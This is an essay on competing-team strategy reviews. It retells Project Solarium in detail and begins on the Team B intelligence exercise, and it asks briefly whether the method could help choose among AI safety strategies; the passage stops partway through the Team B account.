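# Competing-team strategy reviews as a method for choosing AI safety strategies

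## What a competing-team strategy review is

In a competing-team strategy review, someone facing a large decision assigns separate teams to develop and defend rival strategies, hears the teams argue against one another, and then decides. Governments have seldom used the method, and mostly for national security questions. Most discussion of it concerns two American exercises.

In Project Solarium (1953), President Dwight Eisenhower had three teams each develop a different strategy towards the Soviet Union, and heard all three on a single day at the White House. Smith, Clayton and Bray (2025), in *Project Solarium*, recommend that the British government try the method on a couple of its hard problems. In the Team B exercise (1976), George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, let a panel of outside experts write its own assessment of Soviet military aims from the same secret data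 that the government's analysts used. Mitchell (2006), in *Team B Intelligence Coups*, describes a panel of hard-liners who hijacked the argument, and critics often cite the episode as a case of politicized analysis.

People who worry about catastrophe from advanced AI face a choice somewhat like Eisenhower's. They disagree about who should build the technology, how fast and under what restraints. An AI safety strategy is a plan that answers those questions with the aim of avoiding catastrophe. Would a competing-team review improve the choice among such strategies, and under what conditions? The two precedents suggest opposite answers, so much of the answer depends on how they differed.

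### The parts of the method

A review starts with a sponsor, the person or body that orders it and sets its question. The sponsor mainly supplies authority. Eisenhower spent about a day on the 1953 project at the start and a day at the end, according to Smith and colleagues, but his backing opened files and freed staff across the government.

The question needs careful wording, because a poorly worded one can decide the outcome before any team meets. *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a US Defense Intelligence Agency manual for training analysts, gives two examples of poor questions. "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" assumes that the weapons exist, which is in doubt. "Who is voting for President Chavez in the election?" is too narrow to be of much use.

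The next step is to choose the alternatives, the rival answers that the teams will defend. Smith and colleagues want at least three, each a coherent view that people in government or experts actually hold and clearly different from the others. Each team then gets terms of reference, written instructions that specify what it must defend and in how much detail. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, wanted the 1953 teams to cover the forces, manpower and money needed, the expected casualties, timetables, relations with allies and the action required of Congress. A team that has to estimate the costs of its strategy and put dates on it will run into difficulties it could otherwise have glossed over, and the decision maker will see them.

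Each team takes only one alternative. Smith and colleagues favour small teams of senior people, led by someone who believes in the case. They also see a benefit in assigning the positions, because an official whose job is to argue for an unpopular strategy can do so without seeming disloyal.

All the teams start from the same evidence. If one team has seen a secret report and another has not, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the report or about what to do in response. The teams can work separately or exchange ideas as they go, and which is better is less settled. Smith and colleagues think isolation preserved the integrity of the 1953 alternatives, but the organisers' plan, which they reprint, provided for frequent joint sessions for the teams to exchange ideas. Isolation keeps teams from drifting towards a compromise, while exchange lets them hear objections while they can still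 answer them.

Then the teams confront one another. Mitchell, a scholar of argument, takes a standard for this from the debate theorists Douglas Ehninger and Wayne Brockriede. Their rules call for full and fair competition in two phases. Each side first presents its view with its most convincing proofs, and then each view has to withstand the strongest attacks an informed opponent can make. Only after both phases does someone outside the contest weigh the arguments and give a decision, which the parties have agreed in advance to accept. If a review stops after the opening presentations, the decision maker still does not know how well any of the strategies stands up to attack.

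The judge is whoever hears the teams and decides. The judge may also be the sponsor, as Eisenhower was. Combining the roles gives the decision weight, but the teams may then know which answer the judge is hoping for.

The last part is a written decision that states what the judge chose, which may combine pieces of several alternatives, and ideally what the judge rejected and why. Without this record, officials who lost the argument can carry on as though they had won it. The 1953 decision was a secret directive, NSC 162/2, which set out the strategy but, as Smith and colleagues note, included nothing about how the administration had arrived at it.

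### Devil's advocates, red teams, war games and committees

Several better-known methods also bring disagreement into a decision, and people use the names loosely.

Devil's advocacy means assigning someone to attack a proposal without requiring them to offer an alternative. US intelligence tried it in January 1974, after failing to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of the previous October. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) describes how General Daniel Graham, who later sat on Team B, had a staff member act as devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. One senior officer asked what was supposed to happen after the advocate had spoken, apart from telling policymakers to worry. A competing team at least gives policymakers an alternative to the original proposal.

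Red teaming means attacking a plan or system to find its flaws. The British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) describes red teams as people who rigorously challenge an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions. The ministry's challenge unit, the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge, ran almost 40 formal exercises of this kind in two and a half years, according to Modern Civil Service's *Wargaming and red teaming* (2023). Such an exercise gives the plan's owner a list of weaknesses but no alternative plan.

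The teams in a competing-team review all belong to the same side and argue about what that side should do. In a war game, by contrast, players take the roles of opposing sides and make moves in an imagined conflict. For example, American officials played both Washington and Hanoi in the Pentagon's Sigma games of the 1960s.

In an ordinary committee review, a series of people question one draft until they can agree on it. The CIA's former Board of National Estimates worked this way, and Marchio cites a 1974 staff study that described one or more board members often acting as devil's advocates in practice. The usual complaint is about the agreed text. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, asked the incoming CIA director to spare him "any consensus language".

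### Strategy questions and estimate questions

Eisenhower's teams had to recommend what the United States should do, whereas Bush's had to assess what the Soviet Union wanted and could do. Much of the comparison between the two exercises depends on this difference.

A strategy question is about what to do, and its answer depends on both facts and values. An estimate question is about what is or will be the case, and later evidence can show its answer to be right or wrong. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) gives examples of estimate questions, such as how many armed Taliban insurgents are in Kabul today and how Israel is likely to respond to a growing Iranian nuclear capacity. In the United States, the most formal answers to such questions are National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the intelligence agencies' joint judgements, which include forecasts, dissents and statements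 of confidence. Joseph Nye, who once chaired the council that produces NIEs, wrote that such work starts with the available facts and then "trespasses into the unknown and unknowable" (quoted in AEI's *The Politicization of Intelligence, Part 2*).

An estimate can therefore be as uncertain as any strategy, but it should not contain the analyst's wishes. The Defense Intelligence Agency divides questions into those of preference, fact and judgement, and tells its analysts that they will deal mostly with judgement and hardly ever with preference. Strategy questions, however, also involve preference. Intelligence can inform a decision about how much risk of war to accept to free Eastern Europe, but two people who agreed on every fact about the Soviet Union could still disagree about it.

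The judge's own values can therefore legitimately influence a choice between strategies, but they should not influence a factual estimate, such as the number of Soviet bombers. A president may choose a costlier strategy because it sacrifices fewer allies, and voters elect presidents partly to make such choices.

Answers to the two kinds of question also differ in how easily they can be checked later. Historians can compare Team B's forecasts with what the Soviet Union turned out to have. They cannot do the same for Solarium, because the United States followed one broad strategy and nobody saw how the others would have gone. This alone may explain some of the gap in reputation between the exercises, since any mistakes in Team B's answers were easier for the public to see.

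Advocacy suits strategy questions better than estimates, since the sponsor wants to see each option at its best before choosing a strategy. An advocate may select favourable evidence, which analysts train themselves not to do when making an estimate. But Mitchell quotes the former intelligence officials Abram Shulsky and Gary Schmitt, who argue that competition over estimates can expose positions the evidence does not support and get unconventional ideas a serious hearing.

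In practice the two kinds of question overlap. A plan to push Soviet power out of Eastern Europe depends on an estimate of whether Moscow would fight to stay. People also mix up the labels. In 1994 the columnist William Safire called for "a prestigious Team B" to propose an alternative policy towards Russia, but that job is much closer to Solarium's. Rival AI strategies also raise both kinds of question, because choosing between them requires estimating whether a method of control will still work on more capable systems and deciding how much risk to accept in return for the benefits.

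### Politicization

Politicization means shaping analysis to fit the conclusion someone wants, whatever the evidence says. In *The Perils of Politicization*, Pillar distinguishes its public form, in which leaders mislead people by using selected intelligence to sell a policy, from the slanting of judgements inside intelligence agencies.

Pillar thinks direct pressure accounts for only a small part of it. Analysts can tell what their superiors want to hear from speeches, meetings and which papers are praised, and they know that an unwelcome paper makes the next one riskier to write. But the pressure is sometimes more direct. John McCone, President Kennedy's intelligence director, sent back a pessimistic draft estimate on Vietnam with instructions to heed more optimistic officials. The analysts revised it, but events proved their original draft right, and McCone apologised.

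Analysts can also slant their assessments themselves. *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* (Warner, 2019) describes a dispute from 1965 to 1970 in which CIA economists wrongly insisted that Cambodia would not let North Vietnam ship arms through the port of Sihanoukville. Some of them later told a CIA historian that they had not wanted to give the Pentagon an excuse to widen the war.

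People also use the accusation of politicization as a political weapon, and Warner thinks scholars have neglected this. In *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, Betts (2025) describes both American parties making the charge against each other at once, but finds far more substance in the one against the Trump administration. So accusations that Team B was politicized are a reason to examine how the exercise ran, but they don't prove much by themselves.

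A competing-team review can most obviously be politicized through its procedure. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal counts using procedural rules to influence analysts' output as a type of politicization, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. A sponsor who words the question or picks the members with an answer in mind can produce a predetermined review, one whose result was fixed before anyone examined the evidence, even if no one falsifies anything. A president's preference has a proper place in a strategy decision, but the estimates behind a strategy review can still be politicized if the team that wants a bold policy also gets to decide how dangerous the policy is.

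### How well the choice among AI strategies fits

The method suits some features of the AI problem well. If a wrong choice could end in catastrophe, making a better one is worth a few months of senior people's time. Informed people already disagree about whole strategies, from stopping the most advanced development to keeping a careful developer in the lead, so a sponsor would not have to invent alternatives and recruit people to defend views they don't hold. Direct evidence is also scarce. Researchers can test present systems, but they have no series of past transitions to far more capable AI whose successes and failures they could count. A decision maker therefore has to rely on arguments, and it makes sense to hear them from people who will attack one another's weak points.

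The most serious obstacle is probably that nobody is in Eisenhower's position. Companies decide what to build, governments decide what to allow, and no government can bind its rivals abroad. Smith and colleagues encounter a milder version of this problem in domestic policy, where many of the means of carrying out a strategy lie outside government, and they leave open whether several leaders could sponsor a review together. They also cite James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who thinks a later commission on cybersecurity did less well than Solarium partly because it had many clients instead of one. A review could still help a single government or company choose its own course, as long as it could carry out every alternative itself.

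The experts also have a stake in the outcome. Many of the people who best understand the most capable systems are paid by the companies that build them, and some critics have staked their reputations on warnings. Such interests are tolerable in an advocate, and the leaders of the 1953 teams were supposed to believe in their cases, but a judge with a stake is much more worrying. The companies' interests also affect the shared evidence, since the companies hold many of the test results that every team would need.

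The pace of AI development is another problem for these reviews. The 1953 teams had about six weeks, and the written directive followed in October, five months after the project began. The United States could wait that long for a policy towards the Soviet Union, and containment then lasted for decades. But an AI strategy drafted in May may assume that systems cannot do something that a new model does by October. A two-week review would lose the costing and detail that make the exercise worth holding, so a sponsor would do better to decide at the outset what kind of news would justify reopening the decision.

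## Project Solarium, 1953

Eisenhower took office in January 1953 after campaigning against the strategy he inherited. Under President Truman, the United States had followed containment, the diplomat George Kennan's idea of stopping further Soviet expansion without attacking the territory Moscow already held. Paul Nitze, a State Department planner, then led the drafting of NSC-68, a secret paper that made containment more urgent, more military and far more expensive. Defence cost $45 billion in 1952, or 68% of all federal spending, according to Smith and colleagues. The Republicans had promised a bolder policy, the "liberation" of Eastern Europe. Most of that language came from John Foster Dulles, who became secretary of state. Eisenhower had gone along with some of the language, but he doubted that the country could carry out the policy.

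### From a conversation to three teams

Late in the afternoon of 8 May, Eisenhower, Dulles and a few advisers discussed the problem in the White House solarium. *Solarium at 70* (Hudson 2023), a history of how people have interpreted the exercise, takes its account of the argument from a 1998 book by Robert Bowie, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff under Eisenhower, and the historian Richard Immerman. Dulles thought time favoured the Soviet Union. He wanted to draw a line that Soviet forces could not cross without triggering general war, and also to push back the gains that communists had already made. Eisenhower disagreed that time favoured the Soviet Union and thought some version of Kennan's original idea could still work. He called for a study of the alternatives instead of overruling Dulles on the spot.

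It isn't clear who had the idea of using teams. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, wrote in his memoirs that Dulles sketched the three alternatives and that Cutler and other aides proposed the teams to the president. Andrew Goodpaster, an army officer who served on one of the teams and later became Eisenhower's staff secretary, agreed that Dulles had prompted the exercise but thought it was typical of how Eisenhower approached problems.

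Cutler set out a plan in a memorandum the next day. Smith and colleagues compare the teams to lawyers preparing the most persuasive case they can for a judge. This comparison is a little too strong, since Kennan, who led the containment team, recalled that its members could say where they disagreed with the position they had been given.

A separate panel wrote the terms of reference. Cutler wanted about five qualified people to spend a week or so on them, and Eisenhower suggested General James Doolittle, the wartime bomber commander, to take charge. Under the plan attached to Eisenhower (1953), *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State*, the panel would also review each team's presentation twice before the president heard it. The teams were to present a first version, spend ten days working on the panel's criticisms, and return with a nearly finished version.

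The same plan listed who should serve and why. The rollback team, for example, needed "imaginative" planners with experience of subversion and of the Soviet satellite states of Eastern Europe. The planners proposed five people for each team, but the teams ended up with seven, mostly officers and diplomats with a few academics. Kennan, whom Dulles had recently dismissed from the State Department, led Task Force A, on containment. Major General James McCormack, an air force officer and nuclear weapons expert, led Task Force B, on the declared line. Vice Admiral Richard Conolly led Task Force C, on rollback.

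All three teams received the same core documents and briefings. The planned briefings were from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA, the State Department and the boards that handled weapons research and munitions. The National Security Council, the president's committee for foreign and military policy, also agreed to show participants a closely held report in which the Joint Chiefs had chosen a military course of action. The most important shared evidence was the intelligence on the Soviet Union, which Michael Gallagher found incomplete and inconclusive in a detailed study that Hudson describes. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, admitted this at the time. The intelligence experts on the teams filled the gaps with their own speculation.

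The teams seem to have formed their arguments separately and compared them later, which would fit both their reported isolation and the planned joint sessions. *United States National Security Policy*, in the State Department's Foreign Relations of the United States series, lists notes from a "first plenary session" on 26 June, about three weeks after the teams started. Eisenhower had already suggested that the teams go over their presentations together before the final day to avoid duplication.

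The teams worked in the basement of the National War College in Washington, under cover of a seminar. Witnesses from other departments were told only that they were helping with a college project. Kennan later said that fifty to a hundred people were involved and that nobody outside knew about it all summer.

### What the teams argued

James Lay, the Council's executive secretary, circulated summaries of the three cases later in July, after representatives of the teams had agreed to the wording. Lay (1953), *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)*, is the best short record of what Eisenhower heard.

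**Task Force A** had to assume that time could work for the West, so that if the United States and its allies stayed strong for long enough, Soviet power would decline, at least relatively, until it no longer threatened them. Kennan's team thought the risk of general war was not high, but it opposed cutting the armed forces on that basis because Soviet intentions could change faster than an army could be rebuilt. It wanted a more self-reliant Europe with less American interference, freer trade, aid concentrated on countries that could use it, and a serious negotiating position prepared for when Moscow was ready to talk.

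The team's boldest proposal was for the United States to offer to reunify Germany as an independent democracy with its own conventional forces. Foreign troops would leave altogether or withdraw to enclaves that could be supplied by sea. The team hoped that Soviet forces might then leave Poland and the other satellites too. The West risked losing Germany as an ally and getting little in return, and in that day's discussion someone asked for a very careful examination before anyone accepted a neutral Germany. The team put the long-run cost at about $40 billion a year or somewhat more, which was above the budget then planned.

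**Task Force B** wanted to warn Moscow that any advance by the Soviet bloc's armed forces beyond its existing borders would start a general war, in which the United States would use its full power. The team had looked for a shorter line around only the most vital countries, but every such line would have meant abandoning overseas bases or giving up large industrial areas to the Soviet Union. If a local communist party seized power without any army crossing a border, the United States would remain free to respond as it saw fit. Congress would back the warning with a joint resolution, and neither the allies nor the United Nations would have a veto.

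The team argued that drawing a clear line would make miscalculation less likely and spare the United States more wars like Korea, which it considered wasteful. It promised steadier defence spending, but not lower spending. The danger was that Moscow might test the line somewhere minor, forcing a president to choose between nuclear war and publicly backing down.

**Task Force C**, by contrast, thought the West was losing ground over time, and expected the Soviet Union to be able to deal the United States a destructive blow within five years. Its members wanted to win the Cold War by every means short of starting a general war, including covert action, propaganda and economic pressure. Under its plan, Chinese Nationalist forces on Taiwan would retake Hainan and then attack the mainland, and American forces would use atomic weapons in Korea if fighting resumed there. By 1965, the Soviet satellites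 were supposed to be free, or so disaffected that they weakened the Soviet bloc.

This was the most expensive plan at first, at about $60 billion in fiscal years 1954 and 1955, though the team expected spending to fall below $45 billion by 1958 and argued that victory would eventually make it the cheapest. The team openly accepted a higher risk of general war. They also expected the allies to object and proposed to reveal the full plan to them only gradually, as successes came in, even though the strategy relied on bases in allied territory.

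The teams overlapped more than their labels suggest. Kennan's team considered announcing that the United States would feel free to use atomic weapons against local aggression, which was close to Task Force B's position. Task Force B said that many of the other two teams' proposals could fit within its own strategy. Both Kennan's team and Conolly's wanted to rearm West Germany. None of the three thought the American economy set a tight limit on defence spending.

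### 16 July and the teams' refusal to merge

Eisenhower set aside a whole Thursday to hear the three teams. The schedule in Cutler's *Memorandum for the Record by the Special Assistant to the President* gave each team two hours and held all questions until after the last presentation, because Eisenhower feared that earlier questions would cut into the later teams' time. About sixty people attended, judging from the list in the minutes of the National Security Council (1953). They included the vice president, the Treasury secretary, the budget director and the military chiefs, so most of the officials who would have to fund or carry out a strategy heard the case for all three.

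Eisenhower spoke at the end. Nobody has found a full record of the discussion, but Cutler noted the main points. Eisenhower said he had never attended a better staff presentation, and that the similarities between the three cases mattered more than the differences. He thought the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one, because there would be no individual freedom after the next global war. He also said Americans had been reluctant to occupy conquered territory properly after past wars, and asked what they would do with Russia if they won. He added that a government that asked a free people for more than they wanted to give over many years would need more and more controls, and would end up with a garrison state. These remarks were a stronger objection to rollback than to either of the other plans, because rollback risked war and required a burst of early spending.

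Eisenhower then asked the teams to meet and combine the best features of their proposals into one policy, and they refused. Kennan's and Conolly's teams disagreed most sharply. The members told Cutler that after six weeks together, they knew they could produce a watered-down compromise but could not really agree on it. Cutler reported this to Eisenhower, who "seemed very put out" and left him to work out what to do.

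One reason they gave was that the teams disagreed about what the Russians intended, which is a matter of estimate, as well as about what to do. Lay's summary of the discussion records several such differences. Conolly's team thought the Soviet Union would never fall apart unless someone forced it to, while Kennan's saw signs that it was already changing. Drafting could not reconcile these forecasts, and the exercise had no procedure for testing them.

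Cutler solved this by handing the merging to other people. The Council's staff wrote the summaries, the Council discussed them on 30 July, and its Planning Board, a group of senior officials from the main departments, drafted a policy. Months of argument followed, in which the Joint Chiefs and others wanted a rapid military build-up, while the Treasury secretary, George Humphrey, and the budget director replied that the country couldn't sustain one. The Council took up a draft in October and adopted a revised version on the 29th, and Eisenhower approved it the next day as NSC 162/2.

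### What Eisenhower accepted and ruled out

The directive opens with two problems, how to meet the Soviet threat and how to do so without seriously weakening the American economy or undermining the country's values and institutions (National Security Council, 1953). Its military answer was a force able to inflict "massive retaliatory damage", since threatening to use nuclear weapons cost less than keeping enough soldiers to fight everywhere. This combination of nuclear threat and budget restraint became known as the New Look.

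Eisenhower adopted the long-term outlook of Kennan's team. The directive set no date by which the country had to be ready for war, and its drafters thought that the Soviet leadership might mellow over time and become willing to negotiate. They also insisted that the United States could not defend itself without allies, however much it spent. But Eisenhower did not adopt the team's plan for Germany. Bowie and Immerman note that Kennan's more radical ideas about neutralising Germany got less attention than anything else his team proposed.

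Task Force B's line survived in a weaker form. The drafters thought it generally wise to tell Moscow which actions would almost certainly lead to general war, and they listed the countries, from the NATO members to Japan, where an attack would bring the United States into such a war. For places like Indochina and Formosa (Taiwan), they left open whether the response would be local or general. They also saw that as both sides built more bombs, general war would become so destructive that threatening it over a small attack would be less effective.

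The Council kept less of Task Force C's rollback programme than of the other teams' proposals, retaining only covert and political pressure on a much smaller scale. It judged that no major satellite could be detached from the Soviet bloc unless Moscow allowed it or the two sides went to war. It had recent evidence for this, since East Germans had risen against their government in June, while the teams were at work, and Soviet control had held. The concept paper that the Council's staff prepared on 30 July limited the scope of aggressive actions and restricted them to Soviet-dominated areas within the free world, which left out Eastern Europe.

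People have never agreed on which team won. Kennan wrote in 1972 that the president had approved his team's concept, and he was pleased that Dulles now had to follow it. The historian William Pickett, who obtained the teams' reports in the 1980s, thought the final policy combined all three teams' ideas. Two other historians, H.W. Brands and Campbell Craig, think Task Force B contributed most, because Eisenhower's real problem was what to do about nuclear weapons. They can disagree because the final text is broad enough to support each reading.

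### Was the result settled beforehand?

If Eisenhower already preferred containment on 8 May, the teams may have spent six weeks working toward a conclusion he had already reached. Immerman argued in 1990 that Eisenhower "stacked the deck so that Solarium would produce the results he wanted". Eisenhower had long believed that a country's military, economic and moral strength had to stay in balance, because if any one collapsed the others would follow. Immerman thinks Eisenhower used Solarium to teach this view to his administration and impose it on them.

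Immerman offers three pieces of evidence, which Hudson calls circumstantial. Eisenhower chose Kennan to present containment instead of Nitze, whose version was more military. He put Goodpaster on the rollback team to moderate it. The organisers also considered a fourth option, a preventive war that might begin with an American nuclear strike, but quietly dropped it early on.

According to the published records, the personnel plan of 18 May named Kennan as chairman of Task Force A and Nitze as a member of the same team, and Eisenhower approved the list a few days later. Nitze was not among the team members who attended on 16 July. Bowie and Immerman believe that Nitze had been the first choice to lead the team and that Eisenhower was behind his rejection. They may be right, but a president determined to keep Nitze's views out would probably not have approved him as a member.

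The evidence about Goodpaster's placement is stronger, because he said himself in 1982 that Eisenhower had put him on the team to restrain it. He also recalled that the team rejected NSC-68's idea that the country faced a particular "year of maximum danger". If restraint was his purpose, he had limited success, because the team still proposed using atomic weapons in Korea and attacking the Chinese mainland, and it refused to compromise with Kennan's team.

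The missing options are a more serious problem. The historian Melvyn Leffler points out that no team was asked to develop a form of détente, a deliberate effort to relax tensions with Moscow. It was a reasonable time to consider one, because Stalin had died in March and his successors were making conciliatory gestures. Kennan's team partly addressed this with its plan for Germany and its advice on negotiating, but its instructions assumed a long contest. Preventive war had also been excluded, so the options ranged from firm containment to aggressive rollback, and containment was almost bound to look moderate.

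Dropping preventive war is easier to defend than leaving out détente. Eisenhower would not have started a nuclear war, largely for moral reasons, and a president can reasonably rule out a strategy for such reasons without hearing it argued. Task Force B considered the option anyway and rejected it. Détente depended more on whether the new Soviet leaders would in fact make real concessions, and a team assigned to argue that they would might have found something useful.

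The teams' views on money are the strongest evidence that the exercise wasn't rigged. Eisenhower's most distinctive belief was that heavy defence spending would eventually damage the economy it was meant to protect. Kennan's team, supposedly chosen to give him what he wanted, concluded that there was "no question" the country could afford its programme for ten years or more, and advised keeping taxes at their current level or raising them. Task Force B thought the harm from inflation could not be weighed against national survival, and Task Force C broadly agreed with Kennan's team. All three teams told Eisenhower he was too worried about the budget. He answered with his warning about the garrison state, and the directive then put the danger to the economy in its opening paragraph.

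So the teams could contradict the president, who was free to ignore them. By May he had probably settled on containment and would have needed a very good argument to abandon it. Hal Brands, another historian, thinks Eisenhower "knew, basically, what he wanted" and used the exercise to stress-test it. The size of the forces, the role of nuclear weapons and the wording of the threat remained open, and officials fought over them until late October. On the definition used here, Solarium was not quite a predetermined review, but its sponsor had a strong favourite and controlled the list of competitors.

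### How the reputation grew

Almost nobody had heard of Solarium for its first thirty years. Hudson found one public mention of it from Eisenhower's presidency, in a 1956 *Fortune* article. Eisenhower left it out of his memoirs. His administration never wrote it up as a procedure, and the Kennedy administration dismantled much of his national security machinery, which it considered slow and bureaucratic. When army interviewers spoke to two former team members, Harold Johnson and Charles Bonesteel, in the early 1970s, each mentioned the project only briefly.

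Eisenhower's reputation began to improve before the Solarium records were released. After Vietnam and Watergate, his presidency began to look calm and competent, and in 1977 his library opened files that showed him far more in command than his critics had supposed. A group of historians known as the Eisenhower revisionists used these papers to reassess him, and they particularly praised his planning methods. In the early 1980s, Pickett went to the library and found Solarium folders that contained only notices of withheld documents, so he filed a Freedom of Information request. The State Department published some of the records in 1984, and Pickett received the team reports the following year. These records gave the revisionists an excellent example of the planning methods they admired.

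The best-known story from surviving participants is that Eisenhower summed up the three cases without notes for up to 45 minutes and showed his "intellectual ascendancy over every man in the room". People usually credit the phrase to Kennan, but Hudson traces it to a 1980 interview in which Goodpaster attributed it to him. Kennan had written about Solarium eight years before that interview without saying anything of the kind, though he did not dispute the story when Goodpaster repeated it in his presence at a Princeton conference in 1988.

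After the Cold War ended well for the United States, strategies from its early years looked wise. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, people who thought the US government had forgotten how to plan proposed Solarium as a remedy. Michèle Flournoy and Shawn Brimley, two defence policy specialists, called for a new one in 2008, and other writers followed. Congress named a commission on cybersecurity after it. In 2021 the foreign policy writer Derek Chollet called it "the most heralded strategic review in U.S. history". Yet Hudson knew of no president who had tried to repeat it.

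The praise may still be right, but Solarium's reputation is weak evidence about the method, since it rose and fell with opinions of Eisenhower and with the outcome of the Cold War. Hudson also thinks the lack of any official account helped that reputation, because later writers could find in Solarium whatever they thought their own government was missing. Some writers credit it with finding a better strategy, others with improving officials' understanding or building agreement. These are separate achievements, and the evidence for each is quite different in quality.

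### Did it find a better strategy?

Containment lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, without a nuclear war. This is the usual argument for Solarium, but it is good evidence for containment and weaker evidence for Solarium, because the United States was already following containment in 1953 and might well have kept to it anyway. The most one can say with any confidence is that the exercise helped Eisenhower avoid a worse strategy. Task Force C's programme of blockade, raids and atomic strikes looks very dangerous in hindsight, and his secretary of state had wanted part of it in May.

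Solarium shaped the final strategy less directly than its admirers imply. Bowie, who watched the drafting from the State Department, said in 1988 that the exercise had not directly produced any policy. The Planning Board took over the material and combined it with other work, including Sequoia, a separate study of military strategy and structure by the Joint Chiefs. The long dispute over the defence budget also shaped the result.

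H.W. Brands made the harshest assessment, in 1989. He thought Task Force B had never clearly defined where its line lay, and that the New Look ran into trouble almost at once because the Soviet Union sped up its own nuclear programme. Eisenhower then let policy drift. The arsenal grew without much of a plan beyond making nuclear threats, sometimes over very small stakes, such as Quemoy and Matsu, islands off the Chinese coast. On this view, Solarium failed at its main task of producing a clear strategy.

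Part of this criticism seems unfair. Lay's summary places the line along the existing borders of the Soviet bloc, which is fairly definite, although it was less clear what would count as crossing it. NSC 162/2 also predicted the larger problem, that growing Soviet stockpiles would weaken the American threat, but it offered no solution. Craig's account is kinder to Eisenhower. According to Craig, Eisenhower kept revising the strategy after 1953 and quietly removed plans for limited war with the Soviet Union because he was sure that any such war would escalate. If Craig is right, some of Eisenhower's most important nuclear decisions came after Solarium and owed little to it.

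Ionut Popescu, a political scientist, objects to choosing a strategy this way. He distinguishes grand strategy, a coherent long-term plan for reaching a nation's highest goals, from emergent strategy, an idea more common in business. Leaders who follow an emergent strategy expect each step to turn out somewhat differently from what they hoped, so they reconsider after each one and may change even their ultimate aims. Popescu thinks Solarium is an example of grand strategy and shows its weakness. Eisenhower wanted to hold down defence costs, but they kept rising. He had relied too heavily on his ability to predict how economic growth, defence spending and deficits would affect one another over many years.

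Hudson replies that Popescu is attacking a view of Solarium that many historians have given up. They value it for the process, for its influence on officials and for the broad principles it established, all of which leave room to adapt. The reply has some force, but it defends Solarium by dropping the claim that it found the right plan. A better answer is that the plan allowed for revision. When Eisenhower approved NSC 162/2, he told the Defense Department to bring the clause on massive retaliation back to the Council if it proved harmful to national security. By August 1954 the administration had a new paper that took account of the Soviet Union's growing nuclear strength. Popescu's point about prediction still holds, and it would apply more strongly to any subject that changes faster than the Cold War did.

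### Did it improve understanding?

The participants' testimony is more helpful here, and it is consistent. Goodpaster said in 1967, long before Solarium was famous, that one purpose was to deepen senior advisers' understanding, since some had little experience of the subject, and to get them past superficial and sweeping proposals. Bowie said much the same. Kennan thought the most useful result was to make officials reexamine what they had been doing and ask whether they could do it better.

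Gallagher gives the best explanation of how this might have worked. He thinks the exercise produced "productive dissent". The teams never agreed and they worked from poor intelligence, but the procedure slowed the administration down and exposed its assumptions before it committed itself. Lay's summary is consistent with this. It shows that the first and third teams disagreed about which side time favoured and whether the Soviet Union could change by itself, and that the second team expected more aggression than Kennan's did. From these disagreements, a president could at least see which beliefs his choice depended on.

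However, nobody measured what the officials knew before or after, and people who took part in a secret project with a famous president are likely to remember it fondly. The teams agreed most firmly that the economy could bear the cost, but this conclusion had little visible effect on Eisenhower or his Treasury secretary. They may have understood the argument and rejected it. Exposing a disagreement is also only the first step towards resolving it. The teams left Washington as divided about Soviet intentions as they had been in June, and the planners had to write a policy that both sides could accept.

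### Did it build agreement?

Solarium is said to have built agreement in the rest of the government, though it plainly did not do so among the teams. The main evidence is what happened to rollback, the third alternative. Glenn Snyder, who published the first scholarly account of the exercise in 1962, thought the failure to adopt any part of that alternative marked the end of the liberation policy. His view carries extra weight because he formed it before Solarium had a reputation that could have influenced him. Valerie Adams, writing in 2006, goes further and suggests that Eisenhower could use the rollback team's own conclusions against anyone who later asked for bolder military action. Rollback's advocates had presented their full case to the president for two hours, with maps and figures, so they could not say he had never considered it.

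Officials seem to have agreed as much because of Eisenhower's authority as because they were persuaded. Bowie recalled that Eisenhower wanted them to hear the arguments and then to hear him say, "This is the way it's going to be." Goodpaster thought the exercise gave the administration a "single controlling idea", so that Eisenhower no longer had to influence every decision himself. The Joint Chiefs and the Treasury still fought over money for the next three months, but by 1954, according to the political scientist Douglas Kinnard, there was broad agreement on the New Look within the administration and among the public.

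It is hard to say how much of that was due to Solarium. Soviet control of East Germany had weakened the case for rollback in the middle of the exercise, and Eisenhower, as a popular general, could probably have imposed containment just by announcing it. But he would have been overruling a secretary of state who had argued for a different policy, in front of a party that had campaigned on that policy. Having rival teams make their cases first let him do this more gracefully.

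## The Team B exercise, 1976

The task in the Team B exercise, unlike in Solarium, was to estimate what the Soviet Union was trying to achieve with its nuclear forces. The exercise followed ten years of complaints about how the intelligence agencies made such estimates.

### The dispute over the estimates

Until 1973 the Office of National Estimates produced the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), using footnotes to record disagreements its board could not settle. Pulcini, in *Breaking the ONE*, dates the office's troubles to the mid-1960s, when the Soviet missile force began to grow faster than the office had expected. In 1966 a State Department official suggested that a mixed group of insiders and outsiders take a fresh look at Soviet intentions. A White House aide dismissed this as "another Gaither panel", referring to a 1957 committee that had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear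 strength.

The dispute became more political under President Nixon, who wanted Congress to pay for a defence against missiles. His case would be stronger if the SS-9, a new Soviet missile, carried several warheads that could each hit a separate target. The office concluded it did not. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told Congress it did or soon would, and complained that the office's search for consensus kept alternative views from policymakers. His complaint was reasonable, but he also wanted a particular answer, and Pulcini finds the same mixture of motives throughout these years. In 1973 William Colby, the new Director of Central Intelligence, abolished the office and gave its work to individual National Intelligence Officers who reported to him. Pulcini thinks Colby may have been trying to prevent a harsher reorganisation by the White House.

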